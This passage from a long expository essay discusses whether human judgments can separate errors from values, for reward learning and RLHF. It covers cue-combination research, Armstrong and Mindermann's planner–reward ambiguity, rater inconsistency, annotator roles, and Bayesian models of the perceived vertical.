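The main objection is that people often combine cues less well than the rule predicts. In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) reviewed eight categories of perceptual task or effect and found departures from optimal behavior in all of them. In cue-combination experiments, some people use both cues but give them the wrong weights, and others do no better with two cues than with one. In one study they describe, people locating an object by sight and sound treated sight as more reliable than it was. Children don't combine cues optimally until about age ten. Rahnev and Denison also suspect that the literature understates such failures, since researchers usually expect to find optimal behavior.

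In a larger, preregistered study, *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation* (2019), Meijer, Veselič and colleagues had 36 people locate sights and sounds. Having both cues made their estimates more precise, in line with the rule, but they relied on sight more than the rule predicts. Both findings can hold because precision depends only slightly on the exact weights. For two equally noisy cues, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and using 0.6 and 0.4 instead raises the standard deviation by only 2%. Dawes's flat maximum has the same cause. Measuring only the gain in precision is therefore a weak test of whether people use the right weights.

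Recent experiments still give conflicting results on whether people combine cues optimally. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), 30 people judged the weight of objects more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better of the two alone, but less precisely than the rule predicts. Six of them did better with a single cue. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (2026) reports that people who judge an object's size by touch combine skin sensations and finger position optimally.

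Some apparent failures to combine cues optimally may come from wrong assumptions about noise. Researchers usually assume that noise is Gaussian and uncorrelated across cues. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* (2023) cautions that it may not be. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (2025) shows that someone who optimally combines cues with non-Gaussian noise can look suboptimal to a researcher who assumes the noise is Gaussian.

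A value learner doesn't need people to be optimal, because researchers can model a suboptimal observer too. Suppose the rater in the fluency example trusts fluency too much, treating its noise variance as 2 when it is really 4. The rater then gives fluency a weight of 0.29 with enough time and 0.50 in a hurry, so three extra units of fluency add 0.86 to the unhurried rating and 1.5 to the hurried one. This model has one more quantity to estimate, but it still predicts that fluency will count for more under time pressure.

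Rahnev and Denison themselves recommend this approach. They want researchers to stop asking whether people are optimal and instead build observer models whose parts can all be tested: the likelihood, the prior, the loss function and the rule that turns these into a response. They illustrate such testing with motion perception. Slow-moving objects look even slower at low contrast, and one explanation is that people have a prior for slow speeds, which has more influence when the image is faint. Later experiments found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast, which this prior doesn't predict.

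In *Credo for optimality*, a published response to their article, Stocker objects to giving up the assumption of optimality because it lets researchers use quantities measured in an earlier task to derive a model for a new one before they have any data from it. Stocker would keep the assumption and add the observer's limits to the model. For example, people's estimates of orientation are often biased away from the orientations they should expect most, whereas a standard Bayesian observer would be biased toward them. Stocker and a colleague explained this by adding a limit on how finely the brain can represent orientations and assuming that it uses this capacity efficiently. The revised model also led them to a new relationship between the size of a bias and how well people can tell similar stimuli apart.

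Stocker and the two reviewers agree that researchers should build detailed observer models and test them, so for a value learner the dispute is mostly about how much to assume in advance. A researcher who doesn't assume optimality has more to estimate from the same judgments, but assuming it isn't enough to prevent overfitting. Rahnev and Denison point out that for any likelihood, loss function and decision rule, some prior makes that decision rule optimal. A researcher who can choose the prior freely can therefore make almost any behavior look rational. Whether data can identify the right combination of these components is a separate problem. Ernst and Banks removed much of this freedom by measuring the noise separately.

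The observer model would lose its advantage in the fluency example if hurried raters didn't notice that their reading had become less reliable. They would keep the old weights, so their ratings would become noisier, but 3 extra units of fluency would still add 0.5, as the old regression predicted. In perception, people do seem to adjust. *Learning new perceptual skills* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged depth from the difference between the two eyes' images together with a second cue. When the researchers added noise to the first cue, its average weight fell at once, both when the second cue was an object's familiar size (60 people) and when it was a sound they had only just learned to use (55 people). Those experiments added noise to an image, so a developer would still have to test whether raters adjust in the same way when they have too little time to read.

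## The case that judgments alone cannot separate errors from values

We can't tell from ratings whether a rater treats fluency as evidence of quality or simply enjoys it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI systems on human feedback, argues that even unlimited data on behavior wouldn't be enough to tell.

Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The learner can predict this person perfectly, but it still has to produce some reasonable account of roughly what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out every practical difficulty, and he considers it wide open.

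A perfect model of a tired radiologist would miss the same tumors. Building a system that outperforms the radiologist requires knowing which parts of that behavior to discard. Machine learning researchers normally prefer the model that predicts better, but two models can predict every diagnosis equally well and disagree about which ones were mistakes, so researchers can't use accuracy to choose between them. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

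He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people come close to acting rationally. He doesn't expect them to work for designing a city. He also doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than modeling their behavior completely.

### A planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann put the same difficulty in mathematical form. They describe a person by two functions. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person values it. The planner p turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The person's policy π lists the action they take in each situation, so

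π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the policy π completely and must infer the reward function R from it alone. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. So behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Each row below explains why the rater in the medicine example picked A, the long answer that gets the key point wrong.

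| Explanation | Planner | Reward | The choice of A was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns the rater's actual choices, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Neither right nor wrong |
| Greedy | Takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the rater actually chooses, 0 for the rest | Right, like every other choice |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the rater actually chooses, 0 for the rest | Wrong, like every other choice |
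| Sensible | Seeks high reward but trusts length too much | High for safe advice | A mistake |
| Reversed | Flips the sign of the reward, then works like the sensible planner | High for dangerous advice | A success, by accident |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate because anyone can construct them mechanically from the policy. Most people would accept the sensible explanation, but the reversed one predicts the same choices in every situation, and an assistant that adopted its reward would try to give dangerous advice.

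The logistic formula in standard reward models has the same symmetry, because flipping the sign of β and of every reward leaves its predictions unchanged. Developers exclude the flipped version by keeping β positive. This assumes that people pick the better answer more often than not, which no set of comparisons could establish.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes no choice, but it also leaves the person's preferences in the same order. Others disappear once a researcher has watched a perfectly rational agent in enough environments. More environments don't help here, because the explanations in the table predict the same behavior in all of them.

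### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

When too many theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Since applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is within a few lines of the minimum length. The reversed pair is only a few lines longer than the sensible one. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to describe the true pair in one character.

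They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and their argument for this is informal. A sensible pair has to specify the exact size of every bias in every situation. For example, in one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much participants would pay for goods, and a sensible pair would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple rule for separating the two functions.

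These arguments show that a sensible pair would be complicated, but human behavior is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior might well compute it from the person's real wants and biases, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of information: someone who knows the policy is still uncertain about the pair. That is true, but it doesn't show how much code the missing information would take.

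Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a problem. Simplicity could favor the sensible pair over it by only a few lines of code, a margin so small that a different programming language might erase it. Two minus signs that cancel are harmless in a physical theory, because the physicist needs only the predictions. A value learner discards the planner and acts on the reward, so one minus sign is left with nothing to cancel it.

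People's statements about their own errors can't, on their own, separate errors from values, because speech is also behavior. Someone who says they ought to be exercising instead of watching television appears to be telling the learner which behavior to discount. But *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) points out that a learner could treat all such remarks as a dishonest politician's speeches, made for their effect by someone who never errs. Until the learner has a reason to take these remarks as testimony, the whole psychological literature is also only more behavior to predict.

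The premise most open to doubt is that behavior comes from a planner and a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a single scale of reward can't represent values that a person is unable to trade off against each other. If they are right, there may be no true planner and reward to find. The theorem would then describe people poorly, but that wouldn't help a learner that fits a reward function to their behavior and then acts on it.

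### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that people can sometimes know what others want. People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will make it possible to infer what people want.

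Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of that hope. In the optimistic version, developers label a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring on an irrelevant number as a bias. The learner generalizes from these and can then read psychology papers and novels as people do. In the pessimistic version, the brain uses much of the same machinery for biases and preferences, so a few labels don't separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste. A learner with too few labels would sort the training examples correctly but misclassify cases less like them, and greater intelligence wouldn't fix this.

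Weak assumptions about a person's rationality may let an observer infer very little about their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks toward zero, it can in general infer the person's preferred action in each situation but not how they rank the alternatives. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each situation. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which people with limited abilities don't. Theorists can also prove that rewards are recoverable for some restricted models of biased users, but those proofs rely on the restrictions for information that behavior doesn't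 provide.

### What settles the matter for a tilted observer

Suppose a person lying partly on one side in a dark room sets a line, and it leans 10 degrees from true vertical toward their head. They may be trying to match gravity and misjudging it by 10 degrees, or they may be reporting, without error, a direction partway between gravity and their head. The settings are the same in both cases, however often the person repeats them.

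In the laboratory, the experimenter can identify errors because they told the person to align the line with gravity and a plumb line shows where gravity points. The plumb line alone would show only that the setting differs from the direction of gravity, which would not be an error if the person had been asked to point the line at the top of their head. The experimenter still assumes that the person understood the instruction and tried to follow it. That is a normative assumption too, though a modest one, and it is partly testable because the experimenter can ask the same person to align the line with their head and check that the settings change.

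In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the instruction fixes the reward R, the experiment records the policy π, and the researcher studies the planner p. A value learner has to infer the reward instead. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* assumes that the reward can be deduced from the planner and the policy together. This fails for a planner that ignores rewards, but it suggests measuring people's errors in tasks where their goal is known, then correcting for the same errors in tasks where it isn't.

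The economist Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for sure. This mirror is worth $2.50, and an attitude to risk can't explain any other answer. On average, people valued the lotteries and the mirrors similarly, departing from the expected value in the same ways. Oprea concluded that well-known attitudes to risk are largely mistakes caused by complexity. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reply in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: comment* that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who made errors on the comprehension questions. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that among the remaining quarter, the pattern disappears at the median but still holds at the mean.

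Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared the riskless twin tasks with two other methods, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. One checks whether people understood the basic facts of the choice, and the other asks how confident they were in it. The three methods gave contradictory results on people's reluctance to take small gambles, and on their tendency to switch from a safer gamble to a riskier one when the chances of winning both shrink in proportion. The riskless twin tasks implied that these patterns were errors, the confidence ratings implied that not showing them was the error, and the comprehension checks found no error in them.

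None of the three methods did well on closer inspection. When people understood that the twin tasks involved no risk, the patterns mostly faded from those tasks but stayed strong in the real gambles. Low confidence often meant only that someone wasn't sure the gamble would pay off, or that they found the options about equally good. The comprehension checks rarely raised false alarms, but they missed a substantial share of errors in the riskless tasks, where the right answer was known. Bernheim and colleagues also doubt any evidence could prove that a person who fully understood the options and picked the best one by their own standards should have had different standards.

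### Reflection, correction and information

One possible way to tell errors from values is reflective endorsement, which means asking people whether, on reflection, they stand by what they chose. A rater might say after a second look that a response's length had misled them. But that is another judgment, with its own cues and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. Philosophers sometimes say that reflection should continue until a person's principles and particular judgments fit together, which they call reflective equilibrium, but they haven't agreed on how to define it.

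Endorsement can still be informative when its biases differ from those of the original choice. Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests treating what people do and what they approve of as two sources of evidence. If someone discounts the future heavily when acting but much less when judging their own actions, the difference may be due to bias. The method can't detect a bias that affects both sources, and it needs a normative assumption about which to trust when they disagree.

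Another option is to show people where their choices conflict and see what they change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people whether they wanted their choices between gambles to obey rules such as transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. About 85% did, while about 10% wanted their choices to obey deliberately absurd versions of the rules. Many people later broke rules they had endorsed. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, people changed the choice in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

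These figures suggest that many violations are mistakes, but the result depends on how researchers let people revise their choices. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the absurd rules and used more neutral language. They also let everyone revise every choice, including people who had initially rejected the rules. Among the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

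They also chose gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. A single random draw decides what each of these two gambles pays:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Gamble 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9, against 38% for Gamble 2. Anyone who cares only about the money should take Gamble 1. In the last column, though, Gamble 1 pays nothing and Gamble 2 pays €30. In an earlier experiment with stakes a third as large, 42% of 90 people chose Gamble 2. They may have wanted only money and miscalculated, or they may also have wanted to avoid the regret of getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid, and calculated correctly. Telling them that Gamble 1 is better assumes that they cared only about money.

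The last candidate, fuller information, defines a person's values as whatever they would choose if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. This works at least partly for the medicine example. A rater who learns from a pharmacist that A is wrong will probably switch to B, which is good evidence that they wanted safe advice. The proposal is less clear when the correction goes beyond facts. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that economists who reconstruct what people would have chosen with correct reasoning implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If there is no such agent, removing the psychology doesn't uncover preferences underneath. Someone then has to decide how much detail a well-informed, clear-thinking version of the rater would want, which the procedure was meant to determine.

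### Judgments with no stable value behind them

A person may also have no value for any of these procedures to recover. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers to several correlated only weakly. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is a judgment someone puts together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It can reflect things they care about, but another wording may bring different things to mind. People sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher rating.

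Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in human feedback on AI. In the PRISM data, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of those 136 cases, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and answer, and the researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

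The researchers selected the 44 cases for inconsistency, so these cases don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably have a preference about. They assumed that a greeting gives no basis for a preference. This is plausible, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

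Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across all the pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

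This shift runs in one direction, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats inconsistency as noise. The shift doesn't show that the verdicts after filtering are better. An annotator who rates almost everything 95 has little opportunity to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Consistent annotators can also share a bias. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and they found no personal characteristics that would let developers screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

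Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't want to discard every unstable judgment. They accept that someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. But if the reward changes with the question, the learner has to decide which question counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people an AI system affects negotiate standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and align the system with those standards. People would then not need a stable preference about every answer, but they would still have to judge whether an answer meets the standards, and they could get it wrong.

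### What the annotator is there to do

Whether a judgment is wrong depends partly on why the designers asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under evidence, they help the designers find out about something independent, which may be a fact or the views of a community. Under authority, they decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares annotators in this last role to a small legislature, whose decisions give the designers a reason to comply even if they disagree.

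| Role | Whom to recruit | What would count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | A departure from what the designers would have said |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | A conflict with the facts |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | A false picture of the community, not disagreement between annotators |
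| Authority | A random, representative group | An unreasonable reading of the question or an unfair procedure, not an unpopular opinion |

A pharmacist can overrule the rater who picked A if the rater's job was to help show which answer is accurate. If the job was to help measure how much detail the public likes, the weight on length is part of the result, and correcting for it would make the measurement wrong. Likewise, removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms may be reasonable if their job is to detect harm and their inconsistency makes them unreliable at it. If they are there to represent the public, removing them takes votes away from the more permissive side and changes 18.6% of the verdicts.

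Developers don't always tell annotators which role they have. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Yet the instructions told annotators to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard. An annotator could have followed company policy, personal conviction or a guess about public opinion. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Similarly, if an experimenter told tilted people only to set the line "upright", some would align it with gravity and others with their own heads.

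Clearer instructions might also let a learner assume less about the annotator. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether developers can get people to express their preferences in the way that a learner's model already assumes. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A developer could ask pharmacists whether the advice about the two medicines is accurate, and ask a sample of the public how much background they want with it. Treating some of the public's answers as mistakes would still require a normative assumption.

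## How research on the perceived vertical recovers cue weights

An experimenter who tilts someone in a dark room knows the person's goal and the right answer, so the remaining question is how the person gets from their senses to a judgment of vertical. In some experiments, the person turns a glowing line until it looks vertical. In others, a line flashes at various angles, and the person says each time whether it leaned clockwise or counterclockwise. The angle at which the two answers are equally common gives the subjective visual vertical, and the spread of the answers shows how uncertain the person was.

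Upright people set the line to vertical with almost no error on average. In 1861 Hermann Aubert reported that people at large tilts, such as those lying on one side, set the line between true vertical and the axis of the head, as if underestimating their tilt. This attractive bias is called the Aubert effect. In 1916 Georg Elias Müller described a repulsive bias at small tilts, where some people set the line past true vertical, away from the head, as if overestimating their tilt. Later studies have often found this Müller effect, even in monkeys, though not in every person. The bias changes from repulsive to attractive somewhere around 45 to 60 degrees. A model that only pulls the line toward the head can't produce both biases.

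### Mittelstaedt's vector sum

In the dark, people sense gravity mainly through the otolith organs of the inner ear, where tiny crystals shift against hair cells as the head tilts. Each ear has two of these organs, the utricle and the saccule. The utricle's signal follows the sine of the tilt angle and the saccule's follows the cosine, so together they give the direction of gravity relative to the head.

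Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1983 that the brain adds a second arrow of fixed length, which always points along the head. He called it the idiotropic vector. He also assumed that the saccule counts for less than the utricle. Glasauer and Medendorp (2026), in *Explaining attractive and repulsive biases in the subjective visual vertical*, restate his equations, which in units of gravity are:

u = sin θ,  s = f · cos θ,  N = √(u² + s²)

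β = arctan[(u/N) / (s/N + M)]

Here θ is the true tilt and β is the angle between the head and the line the person sets, so β equals θ when the setting is correct. M is the length of the added arrow, and f is the weight of the saccule relative to the utricle. Mittelstaedt used M = 0.4 and f = 0.7.

At a tilt of 90 degrees, the equation gives 68 degrees, an Aubert effect of 22 degrees. At 10 degrees, it gives 10.1 degrees. If the two organs had equal weight, the added arrow would reduce the second estimate to 7.1 degrees, but underweighting the saccule makes small tilts seem larger, which slightly more than cancels the reduction. With these parameters, the Müller effect never exceeds about 0.12 degrees.

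The curve fits people's settings well, but the equation doesn't explain why the brain should add an arrow or why its length should be 0.4.

### A prior for being upright

In 1998, Mittelstaedt's student Eggert argued that because people hold their heads upright most of the time, an observer with a noisy sense of tilt should expect a tilt near zero. This prior moves the estimate toward upright, which produces the Aubert effect. But the rule for combining cues seems to exclude the Müller effect, because a weighted average of zero and an unbiased reading of 10 degrees can't exceed 10. Some researchers have therefore called repulsive biases "anti-Bayesian".

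Estimating the weights is also harder here than it was for Ernst and Banks, who measured sight and touch separately before combining them. Gravity acts on the inner ear and the skin at the same time, so researchers can't remove it from one to measure the other alone. In *Multisensory processing in spatial orientation*, Clemens, De Vrijer and colleagues (2011) had seven people do two tasks that draw on the same senses in different ways, then looked for the sensory noise levels that would account for the results of both.

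In one task, people judged the visual vertical at nine tilts, up to 120 degrees to either side. In the other, they judged whether their body was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from a reference such as 45 degrees. Each person spent more than 15 hours on the experiment. Their judgments of body tilt were nearly unbiased, but their judgments of the visual vertical were far off at tilts beyond 60 degrees. *Sensory substitution in bilateral vestibular a-reflexic patients* calls this a paradox, because people can know they are lying at 90 degrees and still misjudge which way is up.

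The model has three sensors. The otoliths sense the head's tilt, the body senses the trunk's tilt through pressure and other signals, and the neck senses the angle between the two. The brain can therefore estimate head tilt directly from the otoliths, or indirectly by adding the neck angle to the body's tilt. It combines both estimates with a prior that the head is upright. It estimates body tilt from the same three sensors but with a flat prior, under which all tilts are equally likely. The researchers chose the flat prior because judgments of body tilt showed almost no bias, so the model fits the difference between the tasks but doesn't predict it.

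The model includes a term for the eyes to explain the Müller effect. When the head tilts, the eyes roll slightly the other way in their sockets. If the brain doesn't allow for this, the line ends up tilted farther from the head by the amount of the roll.

Willemsen (2026), in *Influence of prior experience on spatial orientation and self-motion perception*, lists the fitted values for each person. On average, otolith noise had a standard deviation of 2.4 degrees when upright and grew by 0.16 degrees for each degree of tilt. The other standard deviations were 10.8 degrees for the body sensors, 4.9 for the neck and 12.5 for the prior. The eye term was 14.6 degrees times the sine of the tilt. Putting these averages into the model gives the following weights and settings:

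| Tilt | Otolith weight | Body and neck weight | Prior weight | Estimated head tilt | Eye term | Angle between head and line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 9.2° | 2.5° | 11.7° |
| 30° | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 24.1° | 7.3° | 31.4° |
| 60° | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 41.2° | 12.6° | 53.9° |
| 90° | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 56.2° | 14.6° | 70.8° |

At small tilts the eye term outweighs the prior, and the line ends up 1 or 2 degrees too far from the head. At 90 degrees the prior outweighs the eye term, and the line ends up 19 degrees too close to the head. The otoliths' weight falls by three quarters over this range, so a regression with one fixed weight for each sense would describe the average tilt but misdescribe most others.

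A model with seven free parameters can fit a lot of data, so a separate check matters. Clemens and colleagues had people lie on their backs, where gravity gives no information about sideways tilt, and judge the angle of their head relative to their body. The noise in these judgments matched the neck noise estimated by fitting the model to the other tasks. This match supports the neck noise estimate, but it doesn't test the prior or the eye term.

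### Making a cue less reliable

Another way to test the weights is to degrade one cue and see whether people rely on it less. Alberts, de Brouwer and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Account of Visual–Vestibular Interactions in the Rod-and-Frame Task*, did this with an illusion in which a vertical rod looks tilted inside a tilted square frame. People's sense of vertical shifts toward the frame. The shift was largest at frame tilts of 15 to 20 degrees and vanished at 45, where the square's sides fit two possible uprights equally well.

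Nine people judged rods in three conditions, with 1,620 trials in each. Moving the screen from 95 to 224 centimeters away, which was meant to make the frame a weaker cue, reduced the shift. Tilting the head by 30 degrees, which was meant to make the otoliths noisier, increased it. According to the fitted model, tilting the head raised otolith noise from 2.2 to about 4.3 degrees. The frame's weight peaked at 15 to 25% when everything was upright.

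The model also did better than a descriptive account that fitted a separate curve to every frame angle and condition, which took 109 parameters compared with nine for the model. Alberts and colleagues scored both with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the average was 3,140 for the model and 3,720 for the separate curves. The model still overestimated how variable people's answers were, and for one of the nine people the fitted reliability of the frame rose with distance instead of falling.

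With only one tilted position, they couldn't estimate the prior's width and the eye term separately, because a narrower prior and a larger eye term could offset each other. They therefore fixed the eye term at the 14.6 degrees from the earlier study. They report that letting it vary or leaving it out made little difference to their main findings.

Moving the screen had shrunk the rod as well as the frame. Stapel and Medendorp (2021), in *Panoramic Uncertainty in Vertical Perception*, removed this ambiguity by keeping the distance fixed and rounding the corners of the frame until it was nearly a circle. Rounder frames shifted the 12 participants' judgments less. On average, the ears and other nonvisual senses had a weight of 0.57, the frame 0.24 and the prior 0.20, but the frame's weight ranged from 0 to 0.47 between people. The size of the rounding effect is less certain than its direction,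 because fitting the model to data simulated from known values recovered most of those values well, but not the factors that measured how much rounding reduced the frame's influence.

Motion gives a similar result. When a large scene rotates around a stationary person, the brain partly interprets this as head rotation, and the perceived vertical drifts. Dakin, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Variance based weighting of multisensory head rotation signals for verticality perception*, surrounded a bar with rotating dots and asked ten people to keep the bar vertical. They added noise by making some of the dots' motion random while preserving the average speed. At 16 degrees per second, the bias was 7.0 degrees with no noise, 5.0 with 50% noise and 3.4 with 60%.

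In a further experiment with eight people, noise had no significant effect on perceived speed and, if anything, made the dots look faster, so the bias is unlikely to have shrunk because noisy dots looked slower. But Dakin and colleagues didn't measure how variable each person's sense of the rotation was. Instead, they reduced the visual signal in their model in proportion to the added noise, so that 60% noise left 40% of the signal. The study therefore confirms that people discount a noisy cue, but it doesn't test whether they discount it by exactly the right amount. Three of the ten people hardly responded to noise or speed at all.

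### Whether the cues share a cause

All these models combine the cues as if they came from one source, but someone reading a large book while lying down has to ignore the angle of the page. In a causal inference model, the observer first works out how likely it is that two signals have a common cause, and combines them only to that extent:

P = c · L₁ / [c · L₁ + (1 − c) · L₂]

estimate = P · (combined estimate) + (1 − P) · (estimate from one sense)

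L₁ is the likelihood of the two readings if one tilt produced both, L₂ is their likelihood if they have separate causes, and c is the probability the observer gave a common cause beforehand. Suppose the visual noise is 8 degrees, the body's noise is 5, the observer has almost no expectation about tilt, and c is one half. If the body signals zero tilt and the scene signals 10 degrees, P is 0.86. It falls to 0.53 at 20 degrees and 0.20 at 26, and is practically zero at 60. An observer who always combines the signals, which researchers call forced fusion, would keep the same weights however large the conflict.

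de Winkel, Katliar and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Inference in the Perception of Verticality*, compared these models. Thirty-six people sat on a platform that tilted them by up to 13 degrees while a headset showed the surrounding room through a camera. A motor could turn the camera, so the room could appear to tilt by a different amount. People pointed a rod upward by hand.

When the conflict between the room and the body never exceeded 20 degrees, the causal inference and forced fusion models fit equally well. With conflicts of up to 26 degrees, causal inference fit better by 16 points of BIC, where a difference above 10 counts as decisive. With conflicts of up to 60 degrees, it fit better than forced fusion by 427 points, and better than a model in which people switch at random between their senses by 268. It was the best model for seven of the eight people who saw the largest conflicts.

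Small conflicts did little to distinguish the models, because the models make nearly the same predictions for them. Forced fusion is a good approximation when conflicts are small, but weights estimated from small conflicts would badly mispredict responses to large ones. The typical fitted value of c also fell from 0.82 in the first group to 0.27 and then 0.05 as the conflicts grew. People may have learned during the experiment that their visual and bodily cues often conflicted. De Winkel and colleagues could not estimate the prior for being upright because the fit kept making it extremely wide, so they fixed it at a width that gave it almost no influence.

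### Noise that grows with tilt

Glasauer and Medendorp offer a way to get both biases from the otoliths and one prior, with no eye term. They assume that each otolith organ has constant noise but that the saccule has more of it. Near upright, the cosine barely changes with tilt while the sine changes quickly, so the brain depends on the precise utricle. Near 90 degrees it depends on the noisy saccule. The variance of the sensed angle, in radians, is approximately:

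σ²(θ) = σᵤ² · cos² θ + σₛ² · sin² θ

where σᵤ is the noise of the utricle and σₛ that of the saccule, both in units of gravity. With σᵤ = 0.09 and σₛ = 0.33, the noise is about 5 degrees when upright and 19 degrees when lying on one side.

Suppose the otoliths signal a tilt of 10 degrees. The true tilt could be 0 or 20, and either way the reading is off by 10. But noise is about 5.2 degrees at a tilt of 0 and 8.1 at 20, so the reading is about 1.9 times as likely if the true tilt is 20. The likelihood for a given reading is therefore skewed toward larger tilts, even though the readings for any given true tilt scatter evenly to both sides of it.

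The prior, by contrast, gives more probability to smaller tilts. In this fit its standard deviation is 24.8 degrees, so before any reading, a tilt of 20 degrees is about 0.7 times as probable as a tilt of 0. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood still leaves 20 degrees about 1.4 times as probable as 0. The mean of the observer's belief is therefore above 10 degrees, which is the Müller effect. At large tilts, the prior outweighs the likelihood's bias toward larger tilts, and the Aubert effect appears.

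The result depends on the loss function. The average is the best response for someone who wants to keep squared errors small. The most probable value is best for someone who cares only about being exactly right, and in this example choosing it would produce no Müller effect. Glasauer and Medendorp prefer the average because it is natural to care more about large errors than small ones when setting a line.

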